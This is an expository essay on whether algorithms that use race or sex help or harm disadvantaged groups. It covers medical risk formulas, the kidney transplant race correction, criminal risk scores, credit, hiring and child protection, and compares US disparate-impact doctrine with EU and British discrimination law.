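The best evidence on unequal data comes from *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024). Family history helps doctors judge a patient's risk of colorectal cancer, but some patients don't know their relatives' illnesses and some doctors don't ask. The researchers followed 77,836 adults (69% Black, 31% white) from a long-running study that had recruited mostly at community health centres in 12 southern states.

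Black participants were slightly more likely than white participants to develop the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), but they were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know. Among white participants, a reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of the cancer after adjusting for age, but it did not predict the cancer among Black participants.

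A race-blind model has to give family history the same weight for everybody, and in this one a family history raised the odds by 26%. In the race-aware model, it raised them by 80% for white participants and 2% for Black participants. That model also gave Black participants without a reported history 38% higher odds than similar white participants. When the researchers selected the riskier half of the sample, Black participants made up 66.1% of it under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-aware one. A high score here leads to screening, so using the race-aware model would help Black patients.

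Most of this change probably isn't a correction for poor data, although Zink and colleagues present it as one. About 94% of the Black participants reported no family history, so the 38% adjustment affects far more people than the change in the weight on family history does. Missing records can't explain an adjustment that large. Even if one in ten of these people had an unrecorded family history that raised their odds by 80%, the group's average odds would rise by only about 8%. Zink and colleagues also think that differences in access to care, earlier screening and environment contribute. This matters legally because Hellman's defence covers a rule about what family history means in each group much better than it covers a general upward adjustment for being Black.

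The model's overall accuracy also improved very little. Given a Black participant who got cancer and another who didn't, the race-blind model ranks the first as higher-risk 60.8% of the time and the race-aware model 61.1%, so both are weak predictors. Adjusting for race can noticeably change which groups a programme reaches while hardly improving the ranking of individuals.

### The kidney formula

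For two decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a race-aware formula that hurt Black patients. The formula uses creatinine, a waste compound that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. In 1999 researchers added an adjustment for Black patients to the standard formula. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the adjustment was based on some studies with few Black participants and a false theory about creatinine. A 2009 version, which drew on data from 2,601 Black participants, still multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159.

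A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, and a patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the formula gives both 18 before the adjustment for race. The white patient's waiting time can start, but the adjustment raises the Black patient's estimate to 20.9, so hers can't start until her kidneys get worse.

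The evidence only partly supports the explanation that the race term was inaccurate. Kidney researchers compared the 2009 formula with a new race-free one on 4,050 people whose kidney function they had measured directly. The old formula overestimated Black patients' function by a median of 3.7 points and everyone else's by 0.5. The new one underestimated Black patients' function by 3.6 points and overestimated everyone else's by 3.9. Removing race therefore left the error for Black patients about the same size and widened the difference between the two groups' errors.

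Dropping race therefore helped Black patients mainly by changing the direction of the error. An underestimate of kidney function gets someone onto the transplant list sooner, but it could also do harm, for instance by leading a doctor to withhold a drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* looked for this problem with diabetes drugs in 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones and found very little effect on doses or eligibility.

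A better test can sometimes remove the need to choose whether to include race. Kidney-function formulas that omit race but add a second blood marker, cystatin C, are more accurate than those that use creatinine alone, and their errors differ less between groups. The race term had stood in for something that a better test can measure. But in the diabetes study, ten extra facts about each patient were not enough to replace race.

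A national task force recommended the race-free approach in 2021. According to the registry of transplant recipients (SRTR 2024), the American transplant network banned race-based formulas in July 2022 and began crediting Black candidates for lost waiting time in January 2023. Only Black candidates receive the credit because the old formula had raised only their estimates. The credit compensates particular people for a known error, which makes it easier to defend than a general preference.

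A study published in March 2026 examined the effects in a database of 181,314 transplant candidates. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates had received credit by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly. But transplants overall were increasing during those years, so moving some people up the list may still have disadvantaged others.

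Fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit. Some had no kidney diagnosis until their kidneys failed. Correcting an algorithm years later also requires old data, and other candidates could not prove what their results had been. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 104 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital lacked the necessary laboratory records.

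### Sex in criminal risk scores

In criminal justice a high score usually brings closer supervision or less chance of release, so a group benefits from an algorithm using the trait if a model without it overstates the group's risk, as it does for women. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp tested a federal risk score, which leaves out sex, on 14,310 offenders. Palo Alto University's summary of their results, *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, reports that among people with the same "moderate" scores, 52% of the men reoffended, compared with 37% of the women.

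Suppose women make up 15% of that band. A score that ignores sex would put everyone's risk at about 50%, which is 13 points too high for women and 2 points too low for men. The error is larger for women because they are the smaller group. The simplest correction is to keep the same score but interpret it differently for men and women.

Hamilton, Kobie and Kigerl, in *Comparing meters to yards*, found a similar problem among 241,596 young people in ten states. Tools that ignored sex tended to put girls in a risk category that was too high. Including more girls in the training data, or giving the two sexes equal weight, would have kept sex out of the decision, but neither solved the problem. Building a separate tool for each sex did.

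Race gave a different result. In an earlier study of more than 34,000 federal offenders, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a given score on the same instrument meant roughly the same chance of re-arrest for Black and white people, so adding race would have changed the predictions very little. But the study measured re-arrest, which can differ from reoffending. In the imaginary city with false arrests, race improved the prediction because arrests were only an input. When arrests are the outcome being predicted, false arrests make Black defendants look riskier than they are, and giving the model their race can't reveal the error.

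In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a risk score called COMPAS that took sex into account. Eric Loomis argued that using it at his sentencing violated his right to due process. The state replied that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a score that ignored sex would be inaccurate for both. The court agreed, reasoning that if sex makes the score more accurate, it "serves the interests of institutions and defendants, rather than a discriminatory purpose".

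Few courts have accepted the argument from accuracy so openly, but the decision is a weak precedent. Nobody outside the company knew how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The sentencing judge said he would have given the same sentence without the score. Loomis cited a U.S. Supreme Court case that struck down different drinking ages for men and women despite supporting statistics, but he did not bring an equal protection claim. The Wisconsin court therefore never decided whether accuracy satisfies the constitutional test for classifications by sex. Accuracy also does not benefit every defendant, since a man like Loomis gets a slightly higher risk score when the model includes sex.

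### Credit, and training with the trait

Lenders generally may not put race in a credit score, so researchers have to simulate what would happen if they did. Talia Gillis's *The Input Fallacy* (2022) simulates mortgage pricing by machine learning and finds that excluding race does not guarantee that race has no influence on the prices, because the remaining inputs can carry much the same information. Including race can sometimes reduce the disparity in prices.

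In the bail example with two groups of 100 defendants, removing group membership cut the gap in average scores from 18 points to 9.6, because a prior arrest was only a weak clue to a person's group. If the designer adds neighbourhood, school and shopping habits, the model can predict group membership more accurately and the gap grows back toward 18, so banning the trait has less effect as the data get richer. Including race reduces the disparity in cases like the biased ratings, where the blind model's errors about the group hurt it. But if a group really does default more often for reasons the other inputs miss, and the lender charges for risk, including the trait will raise its members' interest rates.

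Some designers try to get the advantages of both approaches by using the trait in training but not when making decisions (use 4). Zachary Lipton, Julian McAuley and Alexandra Chouldechova criticised this in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018). In one of their examples, an employer hires on experience, and women have less of it on average. If the designer penalises the model for the gap between men and women, it starts to reward long hair, which has nothing to do with the job. Long-haired men gain, and short-haired women may do worse than before. They also prove that a designer who wants a particular balance between groups loses the least accuracy by openly setting a separate cut-off for each group.

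Rambachan and colleagues later reached a related conclusion for an official who cares about equity. Scoring everyone with the same value for the trait avoids the hair problem but cannot correct biased inputs like the ratings.

Separate thresholds can still be a bad idea if the designer chooses the wrong balance. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show this with diabetes screening. When risk is scored accurately, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients are above the 1.5% threshold. To screen 85% of each group, a hospital would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Including race in the model helps an Asian patient with a 2% risk by correctly identifying her for screening, but the higher threshold would then deny her the test.

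### The federal rule on patient care tools

Medicine is also where federal regulators have dealt most directly with trait-aware prediction. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a regulation under that section covering "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts and machine-learning models. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

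The regulation does not ban such inputs. A hospital could keep a diabetes model that uses race if it had good evidence that the model directs tests to the right patients, but it would have had to do something about the old kidney formula. This approach suits the evidence better than a general ban or a general permission.

But the duty to search covers only tools that use the trait as an input. A provider does not have to look for a diabetes score that omits race and understates Asian patients' risk, or for an algorithm that uses costs as a proxy for illness. The general prohibition on discrimination still applies to those tools, but someone has to notice the problem first.

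In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity. The ruling did not concern the part on decision tools, which was still in force at the end of that year. Since *Callais*, a public hospital that uses a race-aware model must also expect strict scrutiny. It would have to explain why no better measurement could replace race, but such a measurement exists for kidney function.

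### Conditions under which the claim holds

Kleinberg and colleagues' claim holds if people in the disadvantaged group do better than the blind model predicts and a high risk score would count against them, or if they are worse off than it predicts and a high score would bring them help. The target has to be accurate for that group, or wrong by an amount that someone can estimate. The data must also include enough people from the group for the model to learn the difference, since a model can fit chance patterns in a small sample.

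An organisation can check most of these conditions before it uses the trait in any decision. It can compare the groups' outcomes among people with the same blind score, then count whose decisions would change and in which direction. If few would change, as in most disease screening, distrust among patients or the legal risk may outweigh the benefit. If many would change, the organisation should first try to measure directly whatever the trait stands in for. The hardest condition to check is whether the target is measured accurately, because if the organisation's records understate a group's performance, its test results will contain the same error.

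## Whether better prediction helps disadvantaged groups once it is used

Much of the evidence for disparate benefit comes from simulations on past records, such as the one in which New York's jail population fell by 42%. Real courts and companies may not follow the algorithm, or may not use its greater accuracy to help the disadvantaged group. A more basic objection is that accurate prediction in an unequal society will perpetuate the inequality.

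### The sceptics' case

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) makes this objection about criminal justice. She compares prediction to a mirror, because any forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police have arrested Black people more often than white people, an accurate forecast of arrests will give Black people higher scores on average. Removing inputs that correlate with race makes the forecast less accurate, and if a designer forces the groups' results to match, the score no longer measures each person's risk. Mayson doesn't think human judgment solves the problem, because a judge who relies on experience also predicts from the past, using less precise records, so the disparity remains and is harder to see.

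A racial gap in arrests can arise because police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, or because the groups commit a particular crime at different rates. To correct for biased policing, a designer would need the true crime rates, which are usually unknown. Mayson concludes that if the state cannot measure a risk without racial distortion, it cannot use that risk to justify coercion. It should not predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easy to count. Where the data are sound, Mayson would change how the state responds to a high score. For example, a defendant who will probably miss court could get a reminder and a lift instead of being jailed, so a group with higher scores would receive more help.

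Whether a tool treats a group fairly also depends on which errors one counts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case, biased against Black defendants. The company that owns COMPAS replied that the score was race-neutral. Mayson explains that both were right about the numbers. Among Black and white defendants alike, about 60% of those labelled high-risk were arrested again within two years. But COMPAS had also given that label to 44.9% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who were not.

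If two groups have different arrest rates, a tool's high-risk labels can be right equally often in both, yet the tool can easily mislabel a larger share of the people in one group who are not rearrested. Suppose police rearrest 500 of 1,000 defendants in group B and 350 of 1,000 in group A. A tool labels 600 people in group B and 300 in group A high-risk, and 60% of the labels are right in each group. The tool has wrongly labelled 240 of the 500 people in group B who were not rearrested (48%), compared with 120 of the 650 in group A (18%).

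Banks and colleagues expect this kind of conflict to spread as AI does. A court will rarely find a single "adverse impact" to measure, and disparate impact law gives judges little help in choosing between several. Banks and colleagues also think the relation between accuracy and equality is changing. Duke Power's diploma rule kept out Black workers and poorly predicted who could do the job, so removing it improved both accuracy and equality. A good model has fewer such errors to remove. If it picks up inequalities that do predict the outcome, it can become more accurate while the gap between groups grows.

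Better prediction can put more people from a group in jail while jailing fewer of them by mistake. As an extreme case, suppose a court has 1,000 defendants from group A and 1,000 from group B and will jail 600 of them. If released, 200 people in group A and 400 in group B would miss court. If the court drew lots, it would jail about 300 people from each group, including about 180 from group B who would have come to court. A perfect model would jail only the 600 who would have missed court. Group B would then have 400 people in jail instead of about 300, but none of them by mistake.

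This argument concerns the gap between groups and does not show that a group would do worse under an algorithm than it does now. Courts don't currently decide at random, and judges make mistakes that may already hurt group B. Banks and colleagues also cite work by Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani, who found that the trade-off between fairness and effectiveness can be negligible in practice. The size of the trade-off has to be measured in each setting.

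### Why a simulated gain may not appear

When Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues held the jail population constant in the New York simulation, missed court dates fell by about a quarter. A city that is worried about crime might prefer that to a smaller jail population. It would release some defendants and jail others in their place, without reducing the number of Black and Hispanic people in jail. A lender can similarly use a better model to cut its losses instead of making more loans. An institution may do this without deciding to, by keeping its old cut-off or number of places.

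People can also ignore the score. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. An override can improve a decision, since a judge may know something that isn't in the file. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-regulated system would show exactly when a person overrode the algorithm, so researchers could check whether the overrides helped.

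### Bail and sentencing

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of defendants they released rose only slightly. More than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020), which adds that judges face no penalty for ignoring the scores. Missed court dates and new crimes by released defendants also increased. Once Stevenson allowed for trends that differed across the state, the scores had no effect on the racial gap in detention.

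Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) suggests why Black defendants gained so little. Judges in whiter counties responded more to the new recommendations than judges in counties with more Black residents. The same judge was also more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white defendant.

The results in Virginia point to a problem that accuracy can't fix, so a better model than Kentucky's fairly simple checklist might help less than one would hope. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared the two states and concluded that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they looked more closely at Virginia, where judges see a risk score when they sentence certain people for felonies. Sentences got longer for people with high scores and shorter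 for people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, so their scores are high, but judges often consider them less to blame and so sentence them leniently. Stevenson and Doleac point out that earlier studies may have mistaken this kind of choice for a prediction error. Their point applies less directly to the New York bail simulation, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court. Even so, a judge may have released a risky defendant because the defendant had children to look after, and the simulation would count that as a mistake.

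*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, tries to separate useful overrides from harmful ones by comparing bail judges who override an algorithm at different rates. It estimates how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events. On these figures, a court that banned all overrides would lose the better judges' useful ones but gain more overall.

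*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for the algorithm, from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and the researchers estimate that letting it decide alone would have made them worse. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The trial covered one county and a simple score, so it doesn't refute the other study, but it shows that an algorithm won't necessarily decide better than a judge.

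A systematic review summarised by Policy Research Associates is more encouraging about race. Most of the evidence indicates that risk assessments do not lead to harsher treatment of racial and ethnic minorities, and more than a third of the articles found that they reduced existing disparities. Support is therefore weak both for the fear that these tools generally make things worse and for the hope that they reliably make things better.

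### Hiring

An employer can learn little from its past hires about groups it has rarely hired. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman address this problem in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), which used records of applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company to build two kinds of algorithm for choosing whom to interview. The ordinary kind picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The exploring kind also gave a bonus to applicants whose chances were more uncertain, so that the company would learn more about unfamiliar kinds of applicant.

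Suppose a model estimates that a typical applicant has a 30% chance of success, with a margin of error of 2 points, and that an applicant from an unusual background has a 27% chance, with a margin of 8. The ordinary algorithm ranks the typical applicant higher. An exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty. If the bonus equals the margin, the scores become 32 and 35, and the algorithm selects the unusual applicant for an interview. Whether she does well or badly, the margin and the bonus shrink for people like her. If she does well, the model's estimate of their chance of success also rises.

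Both algorithms chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters had picked. But the ordinary algorithm selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, while the exploring one selected more. Better prediction could therefore help or hurt these applicants, depending on whether the designer valued learning. The comparison is a simulation based on past records, and it measures quality by the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased. If a model receives race and gives a bonus to groups the company has rarely hired, a rejected applicant can raise the same legal objection as to any other use of race as an input.

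### Credit

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted default on nearly ten million American mortgages, first with a traditional statistical model and then with machine learning. Machine learning was more accurate, but it was less likely to lower the predicted risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of other borrowers.

The researchers then used a model of the credit market to estimate what lenders would do with the new predictions. Slightly more people would get loans, and the racial gap in approvals would narrow a little, but the gap in interest rates among borrowers would widen. An applicant who could not borrow before is better off with an expensive loan than with none, if she can repay it, but a Black borrower who would have qualified anyway may pay more. The researchers attribute most of the change to the newer method's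 flexibility in fitting the relation between default and ordinary inputs such as income, and less to its ability to infer a borrower's race. Stricter rules against proxies would therefore leave much of the gap in place.

### Child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which hotline reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether the child will later be removed from home. Investigation can protect a child, but many families experience it as a threat, so it is not obvious whether a high score helps or harms a family.

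In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with what the score alone would have recommended. If the county had followed the score automatically, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points instead of 9. Human discretion reduced a disparity here, but it seems to have increased one in Kentucky.

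Another study used a technical fault that had caused the county's system to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They used other information they had about the family.

An evaluation that the county commissioned from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince (2019) found that the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case narrowed after staff began using the tool. Staff with the tool may therefore have done better on this measure than either the tool alone or staff without it. But the evaluation compared periods before and after the tool's introduction, so other changes in the county's practice could explain part of the improvement.

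### When the target decides the result

The health algorithm that predicted costs is the clearest case in which the choice of target mattered more than the accuracy of the prediction. Hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that offered extra attention from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their later health. At the score that automatically identified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

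The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. A more accurate prediction of costs would have reproduced this difference.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They got this figure by starting from the existing ranking and replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. When they instead trained new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Changing what the model predicted nearly doubled the share, which is a large effect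 but much smaller than the better-known figures suggest.

| Target | Black share of highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Neither model used race as an input. The second is a less discriminatory alternative if the programme exists to care for the sickest patients. If it exists to save money, the hospital can argue that the second model is less effective because it misses some of the most expensive patients. A court would have to decide what the programme is for before deciding which model predicts better.

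Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score level had been chosen. Some of the difference may reflect eligibility rules or patients who declined.

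The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to make the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost. Black patients had had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and the change cut this excess by 84%. That result also comes from past records, and the study does not report what happened to patients afterwards.

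*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* takes up the same case and shows that a wrong target also changes which inputs a designer should use. Suppose a model predicts arrests because nobody can observe crimes directly. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so adding a defendant's neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests, but it can make the model worse at predicting crime if people in those neighbourhoods offend no more than others. Rambachan and colleagues advised using every predictive input, but they assumed an official who could correct for the difference between the measured outcome and the real one. A designer who can't do that may do better with fewer inputs.

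### Better than what?

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. In Allegheny County, the staff's decisions were more equal than the score alone would have been, and the county's results were also more equal than before it had the score. In 2017, New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail and gave judges a risk score. According to the state courts, its jails held about 3,000 fewer Black people in October 2018 than in 2012, but Black people still made up just over half of the inmates. This was a large benefit to Black residents, but the disparity stayed about the same. It is impossible to say how much of the benefit came from the score, because the state changed its bail rules at the same time.

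The same change can have many true descriptions. Suppose a mortgage lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and its loan officers used to refuse 150 from group A and 300 from group B. The lender buys a model that would refuse 80 and 200, but the officers often override it, so they actually refuse 110 and 240. A rival model would refuse 100 and 180, and the lender would earn the same profit with either model.

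| Who decides | Group A refused | Group B refused | Group B's refusal rate divided by group A's | Group B's approval rate divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 15% | 30% | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| Officers with the model | 11% | 24% | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Model alone | 8% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| Rival model alone | 10% | 18% | 1.8 | 0.91 |

With the model, the officers approve 60 more people from group B and 40 more from group A, so the lender can fairly claim a disparate benefit. A critic can reply that applicants from group B used to be twice as likely as those from group A to be refused and are now 2.2 times as likely. The lender can answer that the same decisions raised the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's from 0.82 to 0.85.

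A rejected applicant from group B who sues under the Fair Housing Act could offer the rival model as a less discriminatory alternative. But her figures assume that the officers would follow the rival model, and they override the present one. If they overrode the rival model as often, some of the 60 people it seems to save from refusal would still be refused. The lender would have to explain the overrides, and may find them harder to justify than either model.

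## How European Union and British law treat the same uses

A lender in Europe with the same two models would face different legal categories. European Union law divides discrimination into direct and indirect. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and a defendant generally cannot justify it. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has the same two categories and stayed in force after Britain left the Union.

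### Discrimination without intent

Computer scientists often equate direct and indirect discrimination with disparate treatment and disparate impact, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out. The match is loose, mainly because direct discrimination does not require intent. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), an English council let people of state pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Peter James, aged 61, had to pay 75 pence while his wife, also 61, did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated against him because of his sex.

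The council's rule did not mention sex. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) explains that British courts treat a criterion as the trait itself if the two correspond exactly, and that EU law is similar. A company that deletes the column for sex is therefore still exposed to liability if another column carries exactly the same information. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) proposes testing whether a model has access to a proxy inextricably linked to the trait and whether it uses that proxy to decide.

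A looser proxy normally leads to a claim of indirect discrimination. Under European rules, Helen Feeney would not have had to prove that Massachusetts meant to harm women by preferring veterans, and the state would have had to justify the preference.

TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), written for the Dutch human rights institute, explains that an organisation's justification requires a legitimate aim and selection criteria that actually help to achieve it. The criteria must also be necessary, so the justification fails if a reasonable alternative would discriminate less, even if it costs marginally more or works slightly less well. A judge could also ask the organisation to show that it took reasonable steps to find such an alternative. This is close to the duty to search that Black and colleagues want American courts to impose, but far from the Office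 of Legal Counsel's position, which favours the employer in debatable cases.

The Dutch institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, published a guide for organisations alongside that report. According to *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), no general threshold like the American four-fifths rule can show whether a gap between groups is large enough to matter. An organisation that finds an unjustified disparity and cannot fix it must not use the algorithm.

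### Accurate predictions about sex

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from using sex in ways that led to different premiums or benefits for individuals under new contracts after 21 December 2007 (European Commission, *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance*, 2011). But member states could exempt insurers if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Two individuals and a Belgian consumer organisation, Test-Achats, challenged Belgium's exemption. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the directive's exemption was invalid from 21 December 2012.

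The insurers' statistics were accurate, but that did not justify the exemption, just as a true generalisation about women was not enough in *Manhart*. This time, the generalisation about drivers had favoured women. Suppose young male drivers cost an insurer an average of €600 a year each and young female drivers €400. If half of these customers are women and the insurer knows nothing else about them, it now has to charge everyone €500 to cover its costs. The women pay €100 more than they did under the more accurate prediction. In *Insurance*, the law firm CMS predicted such a rise for women drivers and smaller annuity incomes for men.

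The Court's reasoning was fairly narrow. Thompsons' *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and ors v Conseil des Ministres* explains that the Court treated men and women as comparable because the directive itself prohibited premium differences based on sex. An exemption without a time limit worked against that aim. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) read the case more broadly, as rejecting the use of sex as a proxy for life expectancy or driving behaviour. Which reading is right hardly matters in hiring, because EU law has no exemption there for accurate statistics.

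The directive forbids charging men and women different premiums, but it does not stop an insurer from knowing its customers' sex. An insurer could probably use Pope and Sydnor's method, which trains the model with sex as an input and then gives everyone the same value for it when predicting, so a man and a woman with the same car and mileage would pay the same price.

### Positive action

The EU's counterpart to affirmative action is "positive action", which member states may allow but do not have to. Weerts and colleagues trace its limits through several judgments about jobs for women.

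In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman were equally qualified for a job as section manager, and the employer chose the woman because women were under-represented at that pay level. The Court of Justice ruled against the employer because its rule gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". In *Marschall* (1997), the Court upheld a similar rule because it had a saving clause, which let the employer choose a man for reasons specific to him. The Court was more lenient in *Badeck* (2000), accepting minimum percentages of women based on their share of graduates and students in each discipline. But in *Abrahamsson* (2000), it struck down a university rule that let a sufficiently qualified woman be chosen over a better-qualified man.

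Diane Joyce, whose interview score in California was two points below Paul Johnson's, might have lost her promotion under *Abrahamsson*, unless the judges had treated two points as a tie. Algorithms often raise such questions. Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer might treat two candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05, and then prefer the one from the under-represented group. One problem is that 0.94 would tie with both 0.90 and 0.98, but those two scores would not tie with each other. Fixed bands would avoid this but would put 0.949 and 0.951 in different bands. The employer would also need a reason for the width of the tie, such as the model's margin of error.

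The saving clause is a bigger obstacle because it requires somebody to consider each candidate and be able to overturn the preference. A company that automatically chose group A applicants who scored at least 70 and group B applicants who scored at least 64 would have nobody doing this. It would also reject a group A applicant with 69 in favour of a group B applicant with 64, although it is hard to call those scores a tie.

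National bodies may be more permissive. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), the Dutch institute found this too broad. It approved a later version limited to disciplines where women held less than 35% of posts, even though reserving a post for women goes well beyond preferring them in a tie.

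British law has separate provisions for hiring and for most other activities. Section 159 of the Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if she is "as qualified as" the other candidate, the preference is proportionate, and the employer has no policy of favouring that group. A score that adds points for every member of the group implements such a policy, so it is very unlikely to qualify. At most, an employer could use a score that ignores group membership to find closely matched candidates, then let a person decide whether to prefer the one from the group.

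Even then, the candidates must be equally qualified. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates as equally qualified because they had all passed its assessment. An employer who treated a wide range of scores as a tie would risk the same result.

Section 158 covers most positive action outside recruitment and promotion, and it has neither the tie-break rule nor the ban on policies. It allows proportionate measures to help a group overcome a disadvantage, to meet its different needs or to raise its low participation. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court relied partly on this section to uphold a housing association's practice of letting its homes only to Orthodox Jews. Section 158 could therefore allow a trait-aware score, such as one used to decide who is offered training or a medical test, if its designers had good evidence of the need.

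### When a correction is not positive action

These limits matter less if fixing a biased model is not positive action. The Dutch institute considered this in 2023 at the request of Breeze, a dating app that shows each user a few profiles a day. Breeze suspected that its algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often, because it favoured people with high predicted match rates and most users were light-skinned. The institute found indirect discrimination. Since Breeze had offered no justification, the institute said the company was allowed, and required, to remove the effect. In the institute's view, this would not be positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

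An American employer in Breeze's position would have to worry about *Ricci*. The Dutch decision is much closer to Pauline Kim's view that removing bias from a process does not discriminate against those whom the bias had favoured. But it is a weak precedent, because the institute's decisions are advisory and the institute accepted Breeze's suspicions without statistics. It also left open how Breeze should make the correction when the algorithm had no data on anyone's ethnicity.

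Weerts and colleagues defend a general version of the same idea. They argue that a company that repairs a biased target or unequal error rates is preventing discrimination, so the strict rules on quotas should not apply. They think the law might even allow a model to use the trait as an input if the trait only affects which facts are relevant, as on Hellman's two tracks. They expect courts to reject a fixed bonus for a group, even one that makes the scores more accurate. Under the Dutch institute's stricter 2026 guide, any use of sex as a variable is direct discrimination unless a statute makes an exception.

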